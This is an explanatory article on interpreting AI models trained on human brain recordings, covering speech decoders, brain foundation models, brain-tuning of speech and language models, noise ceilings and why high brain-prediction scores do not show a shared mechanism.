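# Interpretability of AI systems trained on human neural data

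## Models trained on brain data, and what it means to interpret them

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a machine learning model turns its input into its output. Most of this work is on models trained on text or images, but a growing number of models are trained on neural data, which are recordings of brain activity. Some turn brain signals into speech for people who can no longer talk, some look for seizures or depression in hospital recordings, and some predict how a brain will respond to a film. A few are ordinary speech or language models that researchers have trained further to make their internal states match brain responses.

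Someone trying to explain a model trained on brain data often does not know what the data mean either, a problem that mostly does not arise with models of text.

### Three families of model

A decoder takes neural data as input and predicts something outside the recording, such as a word the person is trying to say, a picture they are looking at, a movement or a diagnosis. Casey Harrell, a man in his forties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles), has used a speech decoder at home for nearly two years. According to HotHardware's *Brain Chip Implant Enables Paralyzed ALS Patient To Speak And Work*, surgeons placed four arrays with 256 electrodes in his left precentral gyrus, a strip of the brain that controls the speech muscles. As he tries to speak, the decoder turns activity there into text, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. *Brain-to-Language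 Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that he has used it at home for over 3,800 hours, producing 1.96 million words at 56 words a minute. It reports a word accuracy of 99.2% on sentences the researchers asked him to copy, where the output could be checked against a script. Johnson's *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* describes work at the same university that turns brain signals directly into an audible voice rather than text, with a delay of 10 milliseconds.

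Brain foundation models are mostly used as decoders in the end too, but they are first trained without labels. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) defines them as large networks pretrained on recordings from many people, tasks and datasets by self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data themselves. BrainLM, for example, was trained to fill in masked parts of fMRI recordings, using 6,700 hours of data according to *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025). Labelled brain recordings are scarce, so these models are attractive because a hospital can adapt one to a diagnosis with comparatively few labelled examples. However, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a comparison of twelve EEG foundation models in which specialist networks trained from scratch sometimes did better.

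An encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting the brain's response from a stimulus or from another model's internal states. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) uses the images, sound and transcript of a video to predict the fMRI signal in 1,000 patches of cortex for each of four people who watched it. Three existing AI models, left unchanged, turn the words, sounds and images into internal activity, and TRIBE learns to predict the fMRI signal from that activity.

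In brain-tuning, researchers take a trained AI model and train it further so that its internal states predict brain responses. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, did this to two speech models, Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, each with 90 million parameters, using fMRI recordings of three people listening to stories from a radio podcast. The tuned models still take audio as input, so running them doesn't require a brain scanner.

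### What the recordings measure

Nearly all the data in this field come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), electroencephalography (EEG), magnetoencephalography (MEG) and implanted electrodes. For the first three, which record from outside the head, the table below follows *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience* (Williams and Henson, 2018). For implanted electrodes, it draws on *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), a review of speech decoders, and on *Functional imaging of the exposed brain*.

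| Technique | What it measures | Detail in time | Detail in space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fMRI | Ratio of oxygenated to deoxygenated blood | About 1 second | A few millimetres, whole brain |
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Milliseconds | Centimetres |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Milliseconds | A few centimetres |
| Surface grids (electrocorticography, ECoG) | Voltage on the exposed surface of the brain | Milliseconds | Under a centimetre |
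| Intracortical arrays | Firing of neurons near the electrode tips, and local voltage | Fine enough for single spikes | Single neurons up to thousands |

fMRI is the odd one out because it measures blood. When neurons in a region become more active, nearby vessels widen and deliver more oxygenated blood than before. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery* describes the time course in healthy people: a very small dip for a second or two, a rise that peaks about four to five seconds after the stimulus, and a further ten seconds or so before the signal settles. A scanner typically takes one image every second or two. Each image therefore carries traces of everything the person heard over the last several seconds, and a model has to undo this somehow. Moussa and Toneva pair each two-second image with the two seconds of audio that go with it plus the eight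 seconds before.

A voxel is the smallest volume element of a scan. *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* estimates that a voxel of about one cubic millimetre covers roughly one to two million neurons and other cells, and most studies use larger voxels. If two groups of neurons inside one voxel do quite different jobs, the recording still contains one number for both.

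EEG and MEG detect electrical events in the brain directly, so they are fast enough to follow thought, but they locate activity imprecisely. According to Williams and Henson, an EEG signal comes from tens of thousands of neurons active together, and fluid, skull and scalp smear the electric field before it is recorded. Magnetic fields are smeared less, though sources disagree about the resulting precision. *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* gives MEG a spatial resolution of millimetres, while Williams and Henson give a few centimetres. With both methods, researchers have to infer which tissue produced the readings taken outside the head, and Williams and Henson warn that this inference is rarely certain.

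Implanted electrodes avoid most of those problems, but *A Gaussian Process Model of Human Electrocorticographic Data* notes that they cover little of the brain, because safety limits how many a surgeon can implant, and that the patient's clinical needs determine where they go. All of Harrell's 256 electrodes sit in one gyrus, so they record that small area very well but record nothing from the rest of the brain.

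Brains also differ from one person to the next. Moussa and Toneva mention differences in brain size (and therefore in the number of voxels), in the folding of the surface and in the boundaries between regions. A finding about a particular voxel in one person therefore doesn't automatically carry over to anyone else. Researchers usually fit a separate encoding model for each participant. Moussa and Toneva instead project everyone onto a common template of the cortex, where the auditory and language regions contain about 30,000 voxels. TRIBE shares most of its network across people but has a separate final layer for each person. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) points out that EEG recordings vary with the acquisition system and the electrode layout as well as with the subject.

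### The noise ceiling

If a person hears the same story twice in the same scanner, the two recordings will differ. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, name three causes: neurons behave somewhat randomly, the brain is always doing other things besides listening, and the recording device adds noise. A model given only the story cannot predict any of this variation. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach given the noise. Researchers obtain it by repeating a stimulus and measuring how closely the responses agree.

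The usual score is a correlation between the predicted and the recorded response on data held out from training. Write S for the variance of the repeatable part of the response, N for the variance of the noise, and n for the number of repeats that the researchers average before scoring. In the simplest case, where the repeatable part is the same each time, the ceiling on the correlation is

ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) )

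Researchers then divide the raw correlation by the ceiling, as in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023), which estimates the ceiling from ten repeats of one test story. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.30 with a voxel's response and the voxel's ceiling is 0.60, the normalised score is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50.

A normalised correlation of 0.50 means the model explains a quarter of the explainable variance, not half, because explained variance is the square of the correlation. Here the model accounts for 9% of the voxel's variance, and a perfect model would account for 36%. By the same calculation, TRIBE's average normalised correlation of 0.54 comes to roughly three tenths of the explainable variance.

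A related mistake is to leave out the square root in the formula. If two single recordings of the voxel correlate at 0.36, the ceiling for a model is √0.36 = 0.60. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) explains that the ceiling is higher than 0.36 because a perfect prediction contains no noise, so only one side of the comparison is noisy. Someone who uses 0.36 as the ceiling will report 0.30 / 0.36 = 0.83 and think the model has little room to improve. Maier and colleagues credit van Bree and colleagues (2025) with showing that this mistake inflates published scores.

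Raw correlations are hard to compare across studies for the same reason. Averaging ten repeats for the voxel above, instead of using one, reduces the noise and raises the ceiling from 0.60 to about 0.92. The raw score then rises from 0.30 to about 0.46, although the model is unchanged.

Normalising helps, but the ceiling is itself an estimate from limited data. With about 80,000 voxels, *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes, chance alone pushes some normalised scores above 1, which is impossible for a true ceiling. Maier and colleagues derived formulas for four common estimators, tested them in simulations, and found that the existing methods underestimate the true ceiling in different settings. One method, for example, comes out too low when the "repeats" are really different people, because their responses differ in ways that are stable and that a model fitted to each person could in principle predict.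 A ceiling that is too low makes every model look better than it is. So when a paper reports brain alignment, the usual name for how well a model's internal states predict brain responses, the number depends on the ceiling method as well as on the model. (The term has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values.)

### Where the opacity comes in

A model trained on brain data can be hard to understand because of its training data, its training target, or the internal states it learns. People tend to confuse these causes, which need different remedies.

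People can read a document to see what a language model could have learned from it. An fMRI file contains thousands of columns of numbers, and a reader cannot tell by looking at them what the person was thinking about. EEG is a partial exception. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) describes how neurologists mark the discharges that confirm epilepsy and sleep technicians score the night in 30-second pieces. These specialists identify a disease or a sleep stage from the trace, but they don't read sentences from it.

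A model's target is the output it is trained to produce. Harrell's decoder is trained to produce words, which people already understand. TRIBE and the brain-tuned speech models are trained to produce voxel readings, and for most of the cortex nobody can fully explain what a given reading represents. Such a model may match its target very well without its makers understanding what it has learned to track. Word targets can be ambiguous too. A person who cannot speak aloud produces no sound to mark when each word began, and a single attempt at speech involves articulation, sound, vocabulary and meaning at once. Khajehnejad and colleagues advise treating the labels in a speech decoder as design choices rather than as fixed ground truth.

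Learned internal states are obscure in every large network, and most interpretability methods address only this problem. In models trained on brain data, the inputs, the training targets, or both can also be obscure, depending on the model family. A diagnostic decoder takes in brain recordings, which are obscure, but has a fairly clear target. A brain-tuned speech model has an obscure target, though anyone can listen to its audio input. For a brain foundation model in pretraining, both are obscure, because it learns to fill in missing stretches of the brain recordings it takes in.

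Language models are easier to interpret than models trained on brain data, in large part because text comes with a vocabulary. Text is already divided into words, which recur across millions of documents and have meanings that dictionaries define and speakers largely agree on, so a researcher who finds a unit in a language model that responds to the word "river" already has a name for it. Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Black Boxes* that neural recordings have no such predefined vocabulary, which makes it hard to find patterns that stay consistent across sessions, subjects or brain regions. The signal is continuous, with nothing marking where one item ends and the next begins. A single neuron or electrode can carry several features depending on context, as Khajehnejad and colleagues report for speech. EEG and MEG sensors average together signals from regions whose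 functions have little in common, according to *Microcognitive science*.

Over several decades, clinicians have developed features for describing EEG, such as the power in each frequency band, the coupling between channels, and the regularity of the waveform. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* collects 63 of them. These features are well defined and useful, but they describe the shape of the signal, much as pitch and loudness describe a voice, and researchers can infer little from them about what the person was thinking or why.

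### Present, used, meaningful

Someone interpreting one of these models can make three claims of quite different strength. For example, an investigator might suspect that an EEG decoder's diagnoses of depression are related to the patients' age.

- Age is present in the model. From the decoder's internal activity alone, a simple statistical model can recover how old the patient is.
- The decoder uses age. Remove the information about age from its internal activity, and its diagnoses change.
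- A particular unit inside the decoder means "age", rather than drowsiness, or medication, or something else that tends to change over a lifetime.

A feature's presence is the easiest thing to show and the least informative, because a large network carries a great deal of information that plays no part in its answers. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* tested this across all 945 combinations of three foundation models, five clinical tasks and the 63 EEG features. The feature was present in 847 of them. In 648 of those, erasing it also reduced performance by a statistically significant amount. In the other 199, about a fifth of all combinations, a study that looked only for presence would have found the feature but had no evidence that it mattered.

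Neural data adds a second version of this gap, on the biological side. Williams and Henson warn that a decoder can read information from a recording better than chance even if the brain does not use that information. The decoder may rely heavily on a signal that is only a by-product for the brain. Papers on decoders can move from claiming that the model uses a signal to claiming that the brain uses it, without the new evidence that the second claim needs.

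Working out what a model's internal units mean is harder still, because a person has to name them. Freeman and colleagues worked on POYO+, a decoder that reads what a mouse sees and how fast it runs from optical recordings of neurons in its visual cortex. They chose the visual cortex partly because it is relatively well understood. Their method split the decoder's internal activity into sparse units but did not indicate what any unit stood for, so they matched each unit against the stimulus, a striped pattern that drifted in one of eight directions and flickered at one of five speeds. Many units responded to only part of that range. But the names came from forty conditions that the experimenters had chosen beforehand, and a unit that tracked anything else would have received the nearest available label, or none. That risk is tolerable for a mouse looking at stripes, but it grows when the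 recording comes from a person following a story, because there is no agreed list of what the person's brain might be tracking.

Neuroscientists, clinicians and AI safety researchers have different reasons for interpreting these models. Neuroscientists hope that a decoder or encoding model has found structure in the data that they missed, and that examining it will help them form hypotheses about the brain. For that, they need names for what they find that still apply outside the model. Clinicians mainly need to know what a model uses, such as whether a diagnosis rests on the disease or on some quirk of the hospital's equipment, or whether a speech decoder's fluent sentence came from the patient's brain or from the language model that tidies up the output. *Beyond Accuracy* lists interpretability as something EEG foundation models still lack, despite the need for it in healthcare. AI safety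 researchers are concerned with general-purpose AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) considers fine-tuning AI systems on brain data to make them behave sensibly on unexpected inputs and do what people mean rather than what they literally say. It also places interpretability under assurance, which means verifying that a system works as intended. The two proposals are connected, since a developer who fine-tunes a model on brain data in the hope of making it safer still has to find out what the fine-tuning changed.

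## How fine-tuning on brain responses changes a model's internals

Brain-tuning goes back at least to 2019, when Schwartz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that reads text, on brain recordings of people reading a chapter of a book. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, applied the idea to speech models and gave it its name. Researchers have since looked inside several tuned models, mostly by checking what a linear readout can recover from each layer. They agree fairly well that after tuning, the later layers carry more information about language and less about sound. There is much less evidence on whether this makes the models any easier to understand.

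### The procedure

The multi-participant version by Moussa and Toneva is a good one to follow step by step, because they tested most of their design choices against alternatives. Their two speech models have 12 layers each and had already learned, from 960 hours of audio, to fill in masked stretches of speech. One round of brain-tuning goes like this:

1. The model takes in a 10-second clip of a story and represents it as about 500 internal states, one for every 20 milliseconds. Each state is a list of 768 numbers.
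2. An added pooling layer averages the 500 states into one.
3. A projection head, which is a single linear layer, turns the averaged state into a predicted reading for each of about 30,000 voxels.
4. The training program compares this prediction with the scan of one participant who heard the clip, and takes the squared error as the loss.
5. It adjusts the head and a small part of the model to reduce the loss, then does the same with the next participant's scan.

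The head predicts the recorded scan r as Wh (plus a constant), where h is the averaged state and W is the head's weights. The loss is ‖r − Wh‖², averaged over a batch of 128 clips. All participants share one head, which is possible because every brain is already aligned to the same template.

Most of the model's own weights stay fixed. Moussa and Toneva use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix unchanged and learns a correction to add to it. Each correction is the product of two thin rank-8 matrices, so it can respond to only eight directions of activity. Together, the corrections amount to 0.625% of the model, or about 560,000 numbers out of 90 million. The head is far larger, at roughly 768 × 30,000 = 23 million weights, but the evaluation doesn't use it. The researchers instead measure brain alignment by fitting a new linear model from the tuned states to each person's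 voxels. Anything the speech model retains from the scans must therefore be in those 560,000 numbers.

The simplest option performed best in most comparisons. Higher ranks did not improve performance, and tuning all the transformer weights required more data to reach the same performance. Averaging participants' scans before training, or averaging their losses, did worse than training on one person at a time, possibly because averaging discards signals that only one person shows. Using a separate head for each person or a nonlinear head also did worse. A correlation-based loss was better with six hours of data or less, while squared error was better with more.

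The linear head also makes interpretation easier, because it can only use information that the model already represents in a simple form. A nonlinear head could itself compute much of what is needed to predict brain responses.

### How much the scans can teach

Each of the three participants used for tuning heard 16.1 hours of stories while being scanned every two seconds, which gives about 29,000 scans per person. Slightly fewer are used for training because three of the 84 stories are set aside. Each scan supplies about 30,000 voxel readings as targets, for a total of about 870 million per person. That seems like plenty for adjusting 560,000 parameters.

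The readings are far from independent, however. In *BrainWavLM*, Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tuned a similar speech model on the same collection of scans and examined the linear weights that map the untuned model to the voxels. A hundred patterns captured more than 70% of the variation in those weights across voxels, so tens of thousands of voxels act more like a few hundred targets. Successive scans overlap too. In *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026) used ten repeats of one story to separate signal from noise, and found most of the usable signal in fluctuations lasting 10 to 100 seconds. Overall, the signal had about a seventh of the noise's power.

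Using three participants instead of one triples the number of scans but adds no new audio, because all three heard the same stories. The fine-tuning audio totals 16.1 hours, under 2% of the amount used in the model's original training. With so little new audio and such noisy targets, fine-tuning seems more likely to strengthen features the model already had than to add much that is new.

### What the tuned models gain

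Moussa and Toneva compared their model with the untuned original and with three alternatives, each of which removes one possible explanation for the gain.

| What the model was tuned on | Brain alignment compared with the untuned model |
| --- | --- |
| Scans of three people | Up to 50% higher, and still rising with more data |
| Scans of one person | Higher, but levels off on new people after about six hours of data |
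| Internal states of Llama 2, a text model, for the same stories | Higher, but levels off and always stays below brain-tuning |
| The audio alone, with the original training task | About the same |

The 50% figure is the top of the range. In each comparison, both models' scores are divided by the same noise ceilings, so this percentage depends much less on how the ceilings were estimated than an absolute score would.

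The saving in data is perhaps more useful in practice, because measuring alignment for someone new requires scans of that person to fit the linear model. The multi-participant model matched the untuned model's best score with a fifth of the usual scans, or a little over an hour for a participant with 6.4 hours of scans. A model tuned on one person needed about twice as much data. The gain also carried over to a different study, in which 16 other people listened to a 56-minute piece of fiction. The tuned model scored close to one that Moussa and Toneva had tuned on those same 16 people.

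To test whether any noisy target would improve the model, Moussa and colleagues shuffled blocks of scans so that they no longer matched the audio. Models tuned on the shuffled scans ended up with lower alignment than the untuned ones, so the gain depends on pairing each sound with the right response. It also depends on the model, since alignment with language regions rose by about 30% in Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT but did not rise significantly in the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser.

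### Meaning, or just better phonetics?

Moussa and Toneva report that multi-participant tuning improves performance on two "semantic tasks", though a listener could do either without understanding the words. The first is to identify which of 39 phonemes occur in a clip. The second is to distinguish three kinds of sentence in TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech: sentences that bring out dialect, compact sentences that contain many sounds, and more natural sentences. The evidence that these tasks are semantic is indirect. When Moussa and colleagues tuned speech models on the internal states of text models, performance improved most on these two tasks, and they inferred that semantic knowledge helps with them. The brain-tuned model never did worse than the untuned one on either task, and with enough data it matched the model tuned on Llama 2.

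Moussa and colleagues provided better evidence in the 2024 paper. They compared a word's distance from one that sounds like it ("divine" and "divide") with its distance from one related in meaning ("divine" and "god"). In the late layers of tuned models, the balance shifted towards meaning, while in untuned models it stayed flat or shifted towards sound. Tuned models also improved on speech recognition and on a test of sequence understanding. Emotion recognition, which depends more on tone of voice, improved slightly in one model family and got slightly worse in the other two.

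Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tuned some copies of three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2) towards brain scans of people reading, and other copies away from them. To tune a model away from the scans, they used gradient reversal, in which the head learns to predict the scans while the model beneath it gets the same error signal with the sign flipped, and so learns to make the head's predictions worse. Another head kept the models predicting words as well as before. The researchers then trained probes, simple models that read a chosen property from internal activity, on more than 200 linguistic datasets.

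Models tuned away from the brain did worse overall than controls that went through the same process with shuffled scans, although the results for GPT-2 were weak. Models tuned towards the brain beat the controls in every setting. But the untuned models did better than the brain-tuned ones in some settings, which suggests that fine-tuning on a small set of stories harms performance and that the brain data do not always make up for it. The controls are a better match for the models tuned away from the brain, because both went through gradient reversal. The brain-tuned models did not, so part of their advantage over the controls may come from damage that gradient reversal did to the controls.

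### Which layers change

Averaging over layers can hide a change in which layers encode the information. In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) measured every layer of Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT before and after tuning. They tuned a separate copy on each of eight participants' brain responses, using 25 stories and holding out two.

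In the untuned models, the upper-middle layers predicted language regions best, and the last layers did about as badly as the first. After tuning, alignment with language regions mostly rose from layer to layer, so the last layers predicted them best. Alignment with primary auditory cortex, which handles the sound itself, changed much less, still peaking around the middle and dropping somewhat in the later layers.

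They then trained linear probes on each layer, using audio unrelated to the stories. The paper plots the probes' scores as curves but doesn't give the numbers, so the changes described below are in the shape of the curves, not the size of the scores.

| Probing task | What the probe predicts | Change after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral features | Coefficients that summarise the sound spectrum of a short frame | Early and middle layers still best, late layers slightly worse |
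| Word identity | Which of 35 spoken commands the clip contains | Little change |
| Phonemes | Which of 39 phonemes occur | Higher scores, with the best layers now at the end |
| Sentence type | Which of TIMIT's three kinds of sentence it is | Higher scores, with the best layers now at the end |

Moussa and Toneva conclude that tuning gives the models a more brain-like order, from acoustics in the early layers to meaning in the late ones. They think this makes the models better "model organisms" for studying how people listen. But one result does not cleanly match the stages they set out to find. Listeners are usually thought to go from sounds to phonemes to words, yet in the tuned models phonemes are easiest to read from the last layers, after words. Moussa and Toneva offer two plausible explanations. Knowing the word may help a model identify its phonemes, or single commands may be easy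 to recognise from simple cues such as the number of phonemes.

Some of the pattern may also come from where the researchers attached the head. The head takes the final layer as input, so training most directly pushes that layer to predict the voxels, most of which lie in language regions. That alone could add linguistic information to the final layers, whether or not the brain processes speech in stages. Comparing the tuned models with untuned ones, as this study does, cannot separate the two explanations. Attaching the head to a middle layer, or using targets from a text model, would help.

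Vattikonda and colleagues attached a head to the ninth layer of WavLM, another speech model, and trained one version on brain scans from each of three people and another on the internal states of LLaMA, a text model. They then probed the first nine layers for the sound spectrum and for word meaning, represented by GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Brain-tuning made word meaning easier to decode, with larger gains in the deeper layers, and made the sound spectrum harder to decode in the later ones. Tuning on LLaMA had much the same effect. By the ninth layer the two versions were about equal on word meaning, although the brain-tuned one had gained more evenly across layers and lost more acoustic information.

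So a shift from sound to meaning does not require brain data. Brain-tuning improved brain prediction accuracy slightly more, by 12.5% against 11.1% for LLaMA, and Vattikonda and colleagues take this as a sign that the scans may hold more relevant semantic content. The gap of 1.4 percentage points is weak support for that, because there were only three participants and the brain-tuned version was tested on the task it was trained on. These results show fairly clearly that a model can learn about word meaning from fMRI data without anyone labelling words, which is surprising given how noisy the scans are.

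The choice of voxels also affects what a model gains from tuning. Vattikonda and colleagues found that tuning on the whole cortex worsened prediction in early auditory cortex, even though recordings there are usually good. Auditory cortex supplied only 1,300 to 2,700 of more than 80,000 voxels, and the researchers suspected that the other voxels outweighed these in training. Leaving out the auditory voxels made no significant difference anywhere, which fits that explanation. Tuning on the auditory voxels alone raised the gain within auditory cortex from 4% to 5.5% and made the middle layers more acoustic. When a paper describes a brain-tuned model as "more semantic", this partly reflects how much of the cortex responds to meaning, since the same scans could also produce a more acoustic model.

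In that experiment, the model tuned only on auditory cortex still predicted the rest of the cortex 11% better than the untuned model did, compared with 13% for the model tuned on the whole cortex. Features that help predict one region evidently help predict many others, so choosing voxels gives researchers only loose control over what a model learns. Tuning on one hemisphere improved prediction for both hemispheres about equally, and tuning on one person improved prediction for the others by at least 7%.

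Brain alignment can also stay the same while the information behind it changes. Moussa and colleagues estimated how much of a model's alignment rested on low-level properties of speech, such as the power spectrum or the way the mouth forms each sound. They predicted the model's internal states from one of these properties, subtracted the prediction, and measured alignment again on what was left. With B₁ for the original alignment and B₂ for the alignment after subtraction, the impact of the property is

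R = 100 × (B₁ − B₂) / B₁

If alignment fell from 0.40 to 0.10, for example, R would be 75%. In language regions, R dropped after tuning in all three model families, including Whisper, whose total alignment had not risen significantly. Tuning had changed what made up Whisper's alignment score, which the total alone would not have shown.

### From slow scans to fast recordings

Vaidya and colleagues tested whether a model tuned on fMRI had learned only the quirks of fMRI. They tuned WavLM on the scans of three people, froze it, and used its states to predict recordings from nine other people, hospital patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. The patients had a total of 1,268 electrodes on the surface of their brains. The target was the strength of high-frequency activity (70 to 200 cycles per second) near each electrode, which researchers take as a sign of how strongly nearby neurons are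 firing. Vaidya and colleagues sampled it 20 times a second, forty times as often as the scanner took an image.

The tuned model predicted the electrode recordings better in every region examined. The improvement extended well beyond 0.25 cycles per second, the fastest fluctuation that one scan every two seconds can capture. The power of the prediction error fell by 1.16% below that limit and by 0.602% above it. Both effects are small but highly significant. Training on one scan every four seconds instead made no significant difference, because most of what the scanner records at its fastest rates is noise.

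The fast information comes from the audio, which the model still receives in full, and the model's states already follow speech closely. The scans are only needed to identify which of those states matter to a brain. According to Vaidya and colleagues, the high-frequency activity they predicted is thought to be the electrical signal most closely related to the blood signal in fMRI, so features that help predict one plausibly help predict the other.

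The transfer is good evidence that tuning strengthens something about how people respond to speech, rather than something about blood vessels or one scanner. It is weaker evidence that the brain data were necessary, because Vaidya and colleagues did not try a model tuned on LLaMA's states or on phonemes, and they acknowledge that such tuning can also make speech models more brain-like. Prediction improved most for electrodes in auditory cortex, although earlier tuning on fMRI had made prediction worse in parts of that area. Vaidya and colleagues do not explain the difference.

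### Are the tuned models easier to understand?

If word meaning builds up towards the end of a model and acoustic detail stays near the start, the layer results can help an investigator find the relevant layers sooner. But each layer still has 768 units, and knowing that a layer encodes a lot of word meaning does not explain what any individual unit does.

The training loss does not reward readable units. Suppose someone replaced the final averaged state h with Qh, where Q is a rotation that mixes all 768 numbers together. Each unit would now hold a blend of what every unit held before, and a unit that had responded only to, say, place names would no longer do so. Yet a head with weights WQᵀ would make exactly the same predictions, because WQᵀQh = Wh, so the loss would not change. The rotation would also not affect the results of the ridge regression that researchers use to measure brain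 alignment or, for practical purposes, those of linear probes. Higher alignment and better probe scores therefore don't show whether single units have become easier to read. The units might have, since tuning starts from an existing set and changes them only a little, but researchers would have to examine them to find out.

Interpretability researchers can measure a unit's selectivity, meaning how narrow a range of inputs activates it. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal activity as a few active items, called latents, from a large dictionary. This method searches for directions in the activity rather than examining individual units, so it still works after a rotation. Researchers can also trace circuits, groups of connected units that together carry out an identifiable step. A limited search found no study that applied any of these methods to a speech,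 text or vision model before and after brain-tuning and compared the results.

*Contrastive Learning to Fine-Tune Feature Extraction Models for the Visual Cortex* (2024) describes tuning AlexNet, an older image classifier, on fMRI responses to photographs. It uses image-classification tests to gauge how much the tuned networks differ from the original. Tuning on several people's scans changed the network more than tuning on one person's, but in similar ways. The paper suggests using explainability methods to examine how the tuned and untuned versions process images. That is the right comparison, though the amount a network changes does not show whether it has become easier to interpret.

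Other studies apply interpretability tools to models that have not been brain-tuned. Lepori (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used latents from language models to explain what different parts of the language network respond to. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, kept the weights of three multimodal models frozen, found latents in them that predict brain responses, and showed that removing these latents weakens the prediction. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, also kept everything frozen and generated images that maximise the predicted response of a chosen brain region. Any of these methods could be run on a model before and after brain-tuning.

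Brain-tuning may make a model's features harder to name. Acoustic features have exact definitions, so an engineer can compute the power in a frequency band and check whether a unit follows it. Word meaning has no exact definition, and GloVe vectors only roughly approximate it. A probe that predicts these vectors shows only that a layer contains something correlated with how people use words. If brain-tuning moves a model's late layers away from sound and towards meaning, it may be replacing features that people can specify precisely with ones they can describe only loosely. But a feature that responds to stories about travel may be much easier for a person to recognise than one that responds to some combination of frequencies. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

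The experiment would not be very expensive, because Moussa and Toneva have released their code and tuned models, and the models are small. Someone could train sparse autoencoders with the same settings on an untuned model, a brain-tuned one, one tuned on shuffled scans and one tuned on a text model's states. People would listen to the clips that most activate each latent and describe it, without knowing which model it came from. Each description would be scored by how well it predicts the latent's activity on new clips. The model tuned on a text model's states is the important control, because if its latents became just as clear as the brain-tuned model's, the improvement would come from having learned more about language, and a developer could get it without scanning anyone's brain.

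## Why predicting brain activity does not show a shared mechanism

Researchers brain-tune models to raise their brain alignment, and they often take high alignment as evidence that a model processes language or images much as a brain does. Toneva (2026) calls this measure a "brain score" in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. She warns that it can mislead because a model can predict a region's activity well for reasons that have little to do with how the region works, and her own group found one of the clearest examples of this.

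The problem has become more pressing since March 2026, when Meta released a model that predicts activity across the whole brain. Some neuroscientists want to experiment on such models before, or even instead of, experimenting on people.

### How researchers compute a brain score

A brain score measures how well a linear map can turn a model's internal states into recorded brain responses. Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, used a fairly standard procedure on fMRI recordings of six people listening to stories. For a text model, it goes like this:

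1. The model processes the transcript one word at a time, with up to 20 words of context, and produces a state of 768 numbers for each word.
2. A filter reduces the word states to one state per scan. The scanner took a scan every two seconds.
3. Because the blood response is slow, the researchers join the states from six time steps, covering 12 seconds. That gives 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers for each scan.
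4. For each voxel, they fit a weight to each of those numbers.
5. They use the weights to predict the voxel's response to a story they left out of the fitting, correlate the prediction with the recording, and divide by the noise ceiling.

If X holds the model's states, with one row per scan, and y holds the voxel's responses, step 4 finds the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, the map could fit the training data exactly, including the noise, because it has 4,608 weights and only 3,737 training scans. Testing the map on a new story then checks whether the fitted relationship holds beyond the training data.

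But any correlation that holds in every story will pass this test, whatever its cause. A text model's state for a word reflects the word's length, frequency and grammatical role and the topic of the passage, among other things. The regression uses whichever mixture of these best predicts the voxel, and the score doesn't fall if most of the state goes unused. A state that encodes more information is more likely to contain something that happens to correlate with the voxel's response.

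### Letters and sounds

A language model that has only processed text can predict activity in auditory cortex. Toneva attributes this to word length. Words with more letters usually have more phonemes, so the model's states, which track the letters, correlate with activity in auditory cortex, which tracks the sounds. She writes that when her group disrupted a model's information about word length, its ability to predict auditory cortex "immediately vanished".

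The essay does not name the study, but it is probably the one by Oota and colleagues, which Toneva co-wrote. Six participants listened to eleven stories and also read them one word at a time, with each word shown for as long as it lasted in the audio. The researchers compared three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) with two speech models (Wav2Vec2.0 and Whisper).

They then subtracted from the models' states whatever a simple feature could predict and recomputed the brain score, as Moussa and colleagues later did with brain-tuned models. The textual features were the number of letters, the number of words and the variation in word length. The speech features included the number of phonemes, the sound spectrum and how the mouth forms each sound.

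| Region and task | Text models | Speech models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early auditory cortex, listening | High score, almost all of it due to simple textual features | Very high score, with a significant part left after removal |
| Early visual cortex, reading | High score, with a small but significant part left | High score, with a considerable part left |
| Language regions, both tasks | Very high score, most of it left | Lower score, falling to chance |

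Speech models predicted activity in language regions well, and earlier researchers took this as a sign that the models captured meaning. Oota and colleagues found that simple features of the speech explained all of the speech models' success in these regions. Text models still predicted activity there fairly well after such features were accounted for. Two models can therefore both predict a region's activity well when only one of them represents anything beyond the simplest properties of the stimulus.

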